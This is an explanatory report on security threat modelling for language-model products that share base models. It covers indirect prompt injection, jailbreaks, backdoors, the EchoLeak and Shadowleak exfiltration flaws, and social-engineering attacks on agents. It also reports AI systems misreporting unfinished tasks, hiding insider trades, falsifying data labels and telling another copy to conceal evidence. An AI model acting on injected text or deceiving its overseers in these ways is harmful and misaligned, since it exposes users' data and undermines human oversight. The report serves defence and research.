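# Security threat modelling for language-model systems that share base models

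## Threat models and shared base models

A threat model sets out what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which defences the owner relies on. Engineers write threat models for all kinds of software. They are harder to write for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, partly because few organisations train large models and many others build products on them.

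In a hypothetical case, three firms that share no code or customers sell assistants that use the same model. One assistant reviews contracts for lawyers, one checks suppliers' offers against a company's budget and can place orders, and one sorts managers' email. A dishonest supplier writes an offer with a harsh penalty clause and adds a paragraph, in ordinary English, claiming that the customer's compliance department has already cleared the terms and wants no further warnings. The same paragraph causes the contract assistant to leave the clause out of its summary, the purchasing assistant to place the order, and the email assistant to file the offer as routine.

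Two features of the case are unusual. First, the assistants share a *base model*, a trained language model on which others build products, either by calling it through an interface or by adapting its weights (the numbers, often billions, that training sets). An attack that works on one such product may work on the rest. Second, each assistant ran on a *misled model*, one that does what an attacker wants because it accepted a false or unauthorised claim in its input, and each produced a *concealed failure*, in which the visible answer gives the user no sign that anything went wrong. Because the case is invented, only measurement can show how often real products behave like this.

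### The four questions

Threat modelling usually works through four questions. Fifteen practitioners state them roughly as follows in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The questions are older than the manifesto. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that he worked on their wording between 2006 and 2014. He objects to "what are we building?", for example, because it pushes a team to analyse the entire product at once, including parts that it finished long ago and can now change only at great expense.

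Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* answers the opening question by having a team write down what the system does and for whom, list its assets, and draw a diagram of how data moves through it. An *asset* is anything of value in the system that needs protection, such as money and passwords, but also privacy and reputation. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the integrity of the instructions a model receives and of the actions it takes, as well as users' trust in its answers. Teams often under-protect trust and correctness, according to the same guidance. In the purchasing example, a team would certainly list the budget but might well forget the buyer's ability to trust a summary, which the supplier attacked.

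The diagram should also show each *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. The line between the public internet and a private network is the textbook example. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it. The purchasing assistant has at least three boundaries:

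- the supplier's offer enters the prompt (the whole text that goes into the model);
- the model's answer comes back from a service that the firm doesn't run;
- that answer turns into an order in the company's accounts.

Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream.

What can go wrong depends on who is attacking and with what capabilities. An *attacker capability* is something the attacker can control or observe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names four in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI. With query access, an attacker can send inputs to the model and see the outputs. With resource control, they can change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Training data control lets them alter the data the model is trained on, and model control lets them alter the model itself.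 Model control is easier to get than one might think, since NIST counts a public fine-tuning service or openly available weights as enough. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) make finer distinctions, listing seven kinds of attacker. They include the insider, and they distinguish a person who only sends prompts from one who sends many and adjusts each to the last response. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also note that real attackers combine roles.

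The supplier example shows why it matters that attackers can combine capabilities. The supplier needed only resource control to deliver the attack and had no account on any of the three systems. But it could also have subscribed to the contract assistant and tested wordings there until one worked. Because the two assistants share a base model, it would also have learned something about the purchasing assistant.

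Teams often look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist with six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The supplier's trick is spoofing because the supplier falsely speaks for the compliance department. Once the order goes through, it is arguably elevation of privilege as well. Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that a team would catch by thinking like an attacker. According to Microsoft's guidance, a well-written threat names the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For the purchasing assistant, it might read: "A supplier without an account, whose offer reaches the assistant before any employee has read it, falsely claims to have clearance, and the company buys on unchecked terms."

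Under the same guidance, teams should challenge their security assumptions, such as the belief that open-source components contain no malicious code. A firm that builds a product on a shared base model also assumes that the model will behave in service as it did in testing, and probably that an attack on another firm's product affects only that firm.

Teams can easily miss these extra assumptions by following otherwise sensible advice about scope. Microsoft tells teams to focus mainly on what they develop or directly connect to. Shostack wants each team to concentrate on its own part. He concedes that some threats only show up when someone looks at the whole, but thinks that the wider the view, the less a team can act on. For any one team he is probably right. But none of the three firms is "working on" the base model, so each can produce a competent threat model that records the base model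 as an assumption without any of them examining it.

Shostack gives the standard risk-management options for dealing with a threat: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. The purchasing firm could mitigate the threat by requiring a person to approve large orders, or eliminate it by stopping the assistant from ordering at all. It could also accept the risk on cheap stationery, or transfer it by buying insurance. A partial mitigation still counts if it slows an attacker or limits the damage. For AI systems, Microsoft makes limiting the damage the main aim, on the grounds that a model's behaviour is never fully predictable.

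It also rejects ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, because an event that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a global deployment. Instead, it sets priority by impact and uses likelihood only to choose the response, with human review for rare disasters and automatic controls for frequent failures. The example implies billions of interactions a day, far more than most products handle. But a base model receives the traffic of every product that calls it, so an event too rare for any one firm to notice may be routine across all those products.

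The last question is whether the work was any good. Microsoft wants tests that show whether each mitigation works as intended. Shostack looks at whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over the longer run. A firm that calls another company's model has to ask this again whenever the provider changes the model.

### How a product comes to depend on a base model

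Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text using an enormous dataset, mostly from the internet. *Post-training* then turns the model into something people can use. NIST illustrates this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People wrote ideal responses, and the model trained on them. People then compared alternative responses, and a second model learned to predict which ones they preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the original model towards responses that the second model scored highly. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things.

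NIST's diagram uses "base model" only for the output of pretraining. A wider sense is more useful for security, because products depend on whichever trained model they are built on, post-trained or not. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined "foundation model" for much the same thing in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They reported that almost all the leading language systems of the day came from a handful of models such as BERT and T5, and they warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model. Those models have since been superseded, but the economic pressure to share models remains. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, observes in its *SAFEAI Full Report* that the cost of training leads most organisations to take a model from elsewhere, with little or no means of judging the risks.

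The simplest way to use a shared base model is *hosted access*. A firm's product sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and the firm steers the model with a *system prompt*, standing instructions placed before the user's input. The weights never leave the provider. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights and study or attack them offline.

A firm can also change the weights. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on the firm's own examples, and the result is a *descendant* of the base model. (Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service too.) A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set, an *adapter*. In a common design, each large table of weights $W$ gets a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

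$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Counted by weights, the firm's model is almost entirely the base model, but its behaviour can still differ a lot because a small correction in the right place can have a large effect.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest version by averaging each pair of corresponding weights: $W = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The parents need matching architectures and in practice usually have a common ancestor, so a merged model may have a complicated lineage. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Two models trained on the same data can also have something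 in common, even if neither developer used the other's model.

| Route | What the products share | What an attacker can study offline |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The running service, with its weights and updates | Nothing of a closed model, though an open-weight relative may serve as a stand-in |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The starting weights, and the provider's systems | As for hosted access |
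| Fine-tuning of open weights | The starting weights | The whole base model, but not the firm's changes unless it publishes them |
| Adapter on open weights | The base weights, unaltered | The whole base model, and the adapter if the firm publishes it |
| Merging | Part of each parent's weights | Every parent with open weights; with the recipe, the merged model too |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs, and weights only if the student began from the same base | Published outputs of the teacher, and the student if its weights are open |
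| Common training data | The data, or the overlapping part of it | The public part of the data, and any open-weight model trained on it |

The right-hand column matters because attackers who work offline avoid most of the provider's defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list throttling and anomaly detection as defences against an attacker who sends many queries and learns from the answers. Neither works against an attacker who runs a copy on their own machine, where they can also inspect the model's internals. The attacker still has to know or guess which base model a product uses. Closed models can also reveal some of their internals. NIST cites researchers who recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models using only queries.

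### The attacks, and how to count them

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as email, files or payments. The purchasing assistant is an agent because it can place an order. Agents work in a loop in which software carries out the action the model outputs, then returns the result to the model as further input. Hostile text in one result can therefore steer the next action.

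*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if, for example, a customer types such text into a shop's chatbot to get round its pricing rules, and *indirect* if the text arrives in material the model reads during its task, as the supplier's paragraph did.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give a response its safety training was meant to prevent. For example, a user might get an answer to a forbidden request by presenting it as a scene in a novel. Sources differ slightly on how jailbreaks relate to injections. NIST reserves "jailbreak" for attacks by the system's own user, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, or the goal of one. A useful distinction is that a jailbreak gets past the developer's limits on content, while an injection takes the model away from the task its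 user set. The output of an injection may contain nothing that a safety policy forbids, as with an order form.

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a certain project name appears, and then insert a flaw. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, or by publishing a tampered model for others to build on.

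The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim. If the supplier sends 100 doctored offers and 30 lead to an order, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on which aim is stated. If 60 of those offers got a clean summary, counting summaries instead of orders would double the rate for the same attack. The chance of at least one success also grows with the number of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

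*Transfer* is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against. An attacker might refine a text on a downloaded open-weight model and then find that it works on a closed, hosted one. NIST reports that some attack texts found by automated search do transfer, which makes open-weight models a practical route to attacking closed systems. NIST distinguishes transfer from universality, which means that one attack works across many different queries. The attack on the three assistants does not involve transfer, because all three call the same model. The supplier's paragraph only had to work with three system prompts and three sets of surrounding software. If the email firm switched to another developer's model and the paragraph still worked, that would be transfer.

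## How language models are misled by the text they read

The supplier's paragraph in the three-assistant example was ordinary English, and the model acted on it. The paragraph contained no program code and did not exploit a software bug. A similar attack, *SQL injection*, is named after the language that programs use to query databases. For nearly 30 years, attackers have used it to make databases run commands by typing them into web forms. SQL injection can be fixed completely, but there is no known complete fix for prompt injection. Working through one example in both systems shows why.

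### The same supplier in a database and in a prompt

Suppose the purchasing firm has a web page where suppliers type in their name to see how their offer is doing. The program behind the page builds a query by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

`SELECT status FROM offers WHERE supplier = 'Acme'`

The database receives one string of text, and its parser, the part that works out the grammar, uses the quotation marks to tell commands from values. A supplier called O'Brien breaks the page by accident, because the apostrophe ends the value after the letter O and leaves "Brien" where a command should be. O'Brien only gets an error message, but a dishonest supplier can enter a "name" whose second half is a valid command, and the database will run it.

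The fix is a *parameterised query*. The program first sends `SELECT status FROM offers WHERE supplier = ?`, with a placeholder for the name. The database parses that text into a plan to find the rows whose supplier field equals some value and return their status. The program then sends the name separately, and the database compares it with the names it has stored. Because parsing is already finished, the name can't add a command to the plan, whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to keep a list of dangerous names.

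Now the same supplier sends an offer to the purchasing assistant. The firm's software joins the system prompt, which tells the model to check offers and flag unusual terms, to the text of the offer. A *tokeniser* cuts the result into tokens (words and pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

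The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The firm's instructions might be tokens 1 to 200 and the offer tokens 201 to 3,000, but the same weights process all of them, and any of them can shift the probabilities for the next token. The system never settles on a plan that the offer can't change. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that "there is only ever 'next token'".

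The firm could give the prompt a placeholder too, by putting markers around the offer and instructing the model to treat everything between them as data. For this to work as well as a parameter, the supplier must be unable to forge the closing marker, which ordinary software can ensure by stripping out anything in the offer that looks like one. The model must also never act on the text between the markers. Training can make it much less likely to do so, but nothing guarantees that it won't, because the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence and influence the next token in the same way as everything else.

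Better markers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant has to interpret the offer to be useful, whereas a database can process "O'Brien" without interpreting it. If the offer gives a delivery time of six weeks, the summary should change. The model receives the claim that the compliance department has cleared the terms as one more statement about the deal, and such statements are sometimes true. A rule that accepted the delivery time but blocked the compliance claim would have to depend on who is entitled to say what. To apply it, the firm would need a reliable judge of text, and the lack of one is the original problem.

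### Confused deputies

A *confused deputy* is a privileged component that a less privileged party induces to act on its behalf. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The purchasing assistant is also a deputy, because it can place orders and the supplier can't.

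The compiler can be fixed by having it open each output file with the permissions of the user who named it. This fix depends on knowing who asked for what. David C argues that a language model is different because it is "inherently confusable". When the purchasing assistant writes an order, the system prompt, the buyer's request and the supplier's offer all shape it together, and nobody can reliably attribute the order to one of them.

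He concludes that firms should stop looking for a cure for prompt injection and manage the remaining risk. A designer should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model can use, and should enforce limits with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He takes from an online discussion the rule that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. The purchasing assistant could then do nothing in the company's accounts while reading a supplier's offer, because the supplier can do nothing there. Designs of this kind make the system somewhat less useful. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries, and he distrusts any product whose seller claims that it stops prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for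 it.

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier places prompt injection in a much older class of attacks, in which a machine treats data as commands. In the 1960s, a whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone that made AT&T's switches connect a call for free. The company changed its tones and tried to keep them secret, but versions of the trick kept working because voices and commands travelled on the same line. They stopped working only after a new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, gave commands a separate channel. Schneier puts buffer overflows (in which overlong input ends up running as program code) and SQL injection in the same class.

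Schneier and David C disagree less than David C's title suggests. Both think that nobody can currently separate a model's data from its commands, that defences will be piecemeal, and that firms should limit what a model can do. Schneier expects that a researcher will "someday" find a way to separate them, so he thinks it makes sense to patch individual attacks and fund research into a new architecture, as AT&T eventually redesigned its switches. David C thinks firms shouldn't plan on such a redesign ever arriving. He worries that engineers who treat the problem as SQL injection will look for an equivalent of parameterised queries and believe a vendor who offers one.

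Schneier seems right about the cause, but David C is the safer guide to defence, partly for a reason neither gives. Separate channels for instructions and data would stop a model from following commands hidden in the data, but false statements in the data could still mislead it. The supplier's paragraph, for example, would still contain the false statement that the compliance department had approved the deal.

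### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a clear example of a confused deputy in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an email, and needed no account and no click from the victim (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in it, and produce an answer that caused confidential data to leave the company. The attacker also wrote the email so that the answer would not mention it, which left the victim little to notice.

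Microsoft had built several defences against this, but the attack bypassed all of them. The email got past a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections because it read like a normal business message to a human colleague. Other defences removed external links from Copilot's answers and restricted which outside addresses the user's browser could contact.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is fair only if a demonstration by researchers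 counts as weaponizing.

The official record of EchoLeak, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), puts it in the same family as SQL injection, as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in what software passes on. That category fits the links well enough but not the email, which misled the model with plain business prose and had no special characters to neutralise.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes Shadowleak, a vulnerability at another company that involved the same combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A crafted email could direct OpenAI's Deep Research agent to collect data from a user's Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims.

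### Social pressure

An attacker can also con an agent by talking to it. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own machine, a Discord account for chat, and memory files it could rewrite. Most also handled email, and none had restrictions on the commands it could run.

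A researcher used urgency to get other people's emails from an agent called Ash, which he didn't own. He asked for help with lost emails, rejected each of Ash's suggestions, accused it of a breach of privacy and said that time was running out. When he then asked for a list in a precise format, Ash returned 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails between other people. In a related case, an agent refused to give out the social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead.

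Appeals to guilt also worked on Ash, which had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, turned down Ash's offer to remove his name, and kept asking for more until Ash had deleted all the researchers' names from its memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people. Ash refused to erase its memory file entirely, and it dropped its promise to leave after one message from its owner.

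Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. He changed his Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where Ash had already refused him, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused again. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the same false name. On his instructions, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access.

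In the most elaborate deception, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory, while he kept the power to edit it. He later added holidays on which agents should behave in certain ways, and a table of banned members. Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down, removed people from the server, and passed the link to another agent without being asked.

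The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags. Another wouldn't forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by asking the allegedly stolen Discord account, and then took each other's agreement as reassurance. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

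Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and their cases can't support an estimate, because they kept trying until something broke, on prototype software with unusually broad permissions. Some of the damage came more from poor engineering than from the model being misled. For example, a permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would have blocked the display-name trick, at least on Discord. But they describe prompt injection itself as a structural feature of these systems rather than "a fixable bug".

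Other evidence suggests that social attacks now work better than technical ones. In *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 attacks from online communities and tested them on nine commercial models. The psychological attacks clearly outperformed the technical ones. The collection leans towards jailbreaks, so it is weaker evidence about attacks hidden in text the model reads, such as a supplier's email. For those attacks, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving access.

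Singh, Abri and Namin (2023), in *Exploiting Large Language Models (LLMs) through Deception Techniques and Persuasion Principles*, tested human persuasion techniques, including authority and social proof, on language models. Their standard for success was low, and their successes included an answer in which GPT-4 called the manipulation of financial data fraudulent and then listed its common forms.

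### How far the comparison with people holds

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. In December, Fortune (2025) reported the company's view that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the comparison with scams is misleading.

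A clerk who pays a fake invoice and a language-model agent that obeys someone posing as its owner have both judged a claim by surface features, such as a name, a job title or an impatient tone, in a channel the deceiver controlled. Some old remedies for fraud therefore apply to both. Calling a supplier back on a number already on file works because it moves the check outside the conversation, and a purchasing system can require the same check whether a person or an agent places the order.

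Language models can confuse who is speaking in a way that people rarely do. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. No worker would do it. People can be fooled about who a customer is, but they rarely mistake part of the customer's order for a message from the manager. A model can make that mistake because it has to infer the source of each sentence from the text.

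Automated search can also find strings of characters that are gibberish to a human reader and still jailbreak a model. Gasmi and colleagues note that such prompts look unnatural, which may make them easier to detect. The strings make no claim that a reader could believe, so they don't mislead the model in the ordinary sense, and a model trained to be as sceptical as an experienced auditor might still fail on them. Attackers can also hide ordinary sentences in a web page where only the model will read them.

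Nothing Ash had learned carried over to the new channel, so Ash wasn't suspicious, as a receptionist would be if someone she had just turned away came back through another door under a new name. An attacker can also rehearse for weeks on another product that uses the same model, while a con artist gets only one or two tries at a particular receptionist.

Some of these differences may be temporary. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 summary of Schneier and Raghavan's essay quotes their view that models' overconfidence and eagerness to please are "training choices", and that the lack of a reflex to stop and ask is an engineering deficiency. They think only resistance to prompt injection itself needs "fundamental advances in AI science". If they are right, developers could soon make agents that check with a person far more often, without having solved prompt injection. Schneier wrote in a comment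 under his 2024 essay that people have millennia of experience with the mistakes of human assistants, whereas AI assistants are still new and changing.

### How often attacks succeed

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent broad measurement. The researchers gave 19 models 40 realistic computing jobs, such as fixing a program or deploying a server, inside sealed test environments. They wrote 56 attacks with goals such as making the agent leak credentials or disable a safeguard, and placed them in material the agent would come across during its work, including files and terminal output. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. A second model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced what the agent did, which required more than the agent noticing or quoting the hostile text.

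On average, the judge found 19.6% of runs compromised. Automated checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file, gave 15.4%. Outright refusals were very rare, at 1% of runs or fewer for every model. The results for seven of the models show why the average needs care:

| Model | Compromised, by the judge | Compromised, by automated checks | Jobs completed without an attack, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
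| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. Google's newer Flash-Lite model did more than twice as badly as the older one. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the older model may have seemed safer partly because it was less capable, since an agent that can barely do its own task will often fail at the attacker's too. GPT-5 tended to treat injected instructions as a normal prerequisite of the user's task and carried them out alongside it. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

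The best score in the table, 3.2%, is misleading because a spending limit cut short Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the score as robustness. The judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss compromises, which suggests that the 19.6% may be too low. The average also gives a retired model as much weight as GPT-5.4.

An attack's success depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that runs an agent's loop. All these runs used one simple harness. When the team replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 102 (22.4%) worked again. A figure from INFUSE therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a firm can't use it as a measure of its own product's risk. Low success rates against a fixed set of attacks also give little evidence of how a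 model would fare against a determined attacker. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which people produced over 8,000 successful injections and beat all 13 models included.

### Why a misled model is not an ordinary bug

Programmers can usually trace an ordinary bug to a specific fault, such as the line that pastes a name into a query in the web page that O'Brien broke. EchoLeak had faults like this too, including a link filter that missed one way of writing a link. But no such line makes the model follow the email. It does so because of the same billions of weights that let Copilot follow its user's requests.

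With a bug, the same input in the same state also usually gives the same failure. An attack on a language model may not give the same result each time, because the model's software normally picks each token partly at random and the text around the attack differs from one user to the next. A tester therefore gets a success rate instead of a yes or no. INFUSE ran each combination of model, job and attack only once, so its 19.6% could mean that about a fifth of the combinations always work, that every one of them works about a fifth of the time, or anything in between. In the first case, a firm could find the dangerous combinations and block them. In the second, an attacker could keep trying, with about a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent tries.

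Testing cannot show that a model is safe from prompt injection. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This estimate also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a real attacker will look for a different kind. A parameterised database query doesn't need such a test to show that it is safe from injection, because the database parses the query before it inserts the user's input.

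Most remedies for a misled model only make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas patching a software bug removes it. Nguyen and colleagues tested several remedies on five models, using attacks and tasks they had picked because agents did badly on them. Without a defence, 58.2% of these runs ended in compromise. Explicit warnings in the prompt against following injected instructions reduced that to 14.3%. With the warnings, one model completed far more of its ordinary tasks, while another's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points. Two separate guard models, built to screen chats for unsafe content, reduced the compromise rate only to about 44%.

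Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by stripping certain links and images out of external content before Copilot reads it, and by offering options that restrict external communications. Steps like these can permanently close a particular route, because they work however persuasive the next email is, but they don't close other routes. In October 2025, four months after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft published another flaw, CVE-2025-59252, in the Copilot built into Word. The GCVE record again describes command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, but it gives too little detail to tell whether the two flaws had a common cause.

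## Failures hidden behind a normal-looking answer

A victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, as did the users of the three assistants in the supplier example. Many software faults are found because a program crashes or someone complains about a strange result, but users have no reason to complain about an answer that looks right.

Researchers and journalists often call such answers deceptive. They may mean that the answer was false, that it hid a failure, or that the model was pursuing an aim of its own, and each claim needs different evidence.

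### Error, concealment and deception

The most modest claim is that the model made a false statement in error, which a reviewer can check by comparing the statement with the facts. A claim of concealed failure requires records of both what the system did and what the user saw. Those records can't establish *strategic deception*, which is misleading output that serves a goal of the model itself, because that is a claim about what caused the output.

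A false statement is also a concealed failure if nothing in the answer would make the user doubt it. But a failure can be concealed even when every sentence is true, for example if the contract assistant's summary leaves out the penalty clause.

Suppose a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist. The failure is concealed because the citation looks like any other, but a search of the court's records shows that it is false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats the invented citation as the standard example of misleading output without a goal. Training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation, and the model produced it without reasoning about what the reader would believe. Showing strategic deception would require evidence that the model had information that the case was fictitious and selected the citation because it would mislead the reader.

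An agent that reports a task as done when it isn't is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its current flagship model, describes a test of this behaviour on coding tasks that tend to elicit misleading final reports, such as false claims to have finished an action or checked the result. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task needed a search tool that wasn't working, and Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the rates don't describe normal use. Investigators can establish that an agent concealed a failure by comparing the run's log with its report. They usually can't tell from the log whether the agent misread an error message, had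 learned in training that finished-sounding reports score well, or misreported to serve some further goal.

In the third case, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys and returns a tidy summary. The log shows that it marked the message as read, but the summary omits this, so the failure is concealed. However, the attacker supplied both the goal and the idea of concealment. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The script may deceive the listener, but the reader didn't come up with the deception.

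### The dispute over the word "deception"

Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and denies it. Someone who saw only those runs would think it lied to hide the trade, although the two coin flips are independent.

A single lie from a language model may be an unlikely random draw, even if the model strongly favoured the truth. Researchers can check this by looking at the probability the model gave each answer. Even a model that favours a false answer may do so for reasons unrelated to any advantage. Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of lie. Denying a trade that happened protects the model's gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. If the model favours only the profitable lie, the advantage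 is probably part of the cause.

Shkolnikov also asks where the strategy came from. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied both the role and the objective. This requirement seems too strict if it is meant to rule out real deception, since everything a model does comes from its training or its prompt, and it is hard to say what would pass. His test for advantage is more useful because researchers can run it. In his own experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but in other cases what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer.

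Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal why it acted. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model "secretly" picks a number from 1 to 10, replies only that it is done, and names the number several turns later. If the software removes all randomness up to the last reply, the model reaches that point in the same state in every game, yet its final answers can still differ, so it can't have chosen a different number beforehand in each game. For the same reason, if a firm asks its email assistant why it marked a message as read, the explanation is new text and may have nothing to do with the cause.

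Other researchers define deception differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires that the model deliberately try to create or maintain a belief it considers false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) looks for observable behaviour that could mislead people and takes no position on what the model believes. *AI Deception* (2025) falls between the two, requiring that an output reliably causes a false belief, that someone acts on the belief, and that the system stands to gain. Under this definition, even a hallucination can count as deception, and no one has to infer intent.

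*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that definitions of deception based on belief are hard to apply because what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and because models readily treat the description of a situation as a role to play. It also warns that researchers who avoid talking about mental states will find it difficult to discuss strategic deception at all. Much of this dispute is about what the word "deception" means, so two people can agree on every event in a log and still disagree about whether the model deceived anyone.

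Some recent evidence does point towards the stronger claim. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The Astra card also describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of another 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The falsification therefore seems to depend on the stakes, although a prompt that stresses accuracy could also make a model more careful.

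### The March 2026 competition

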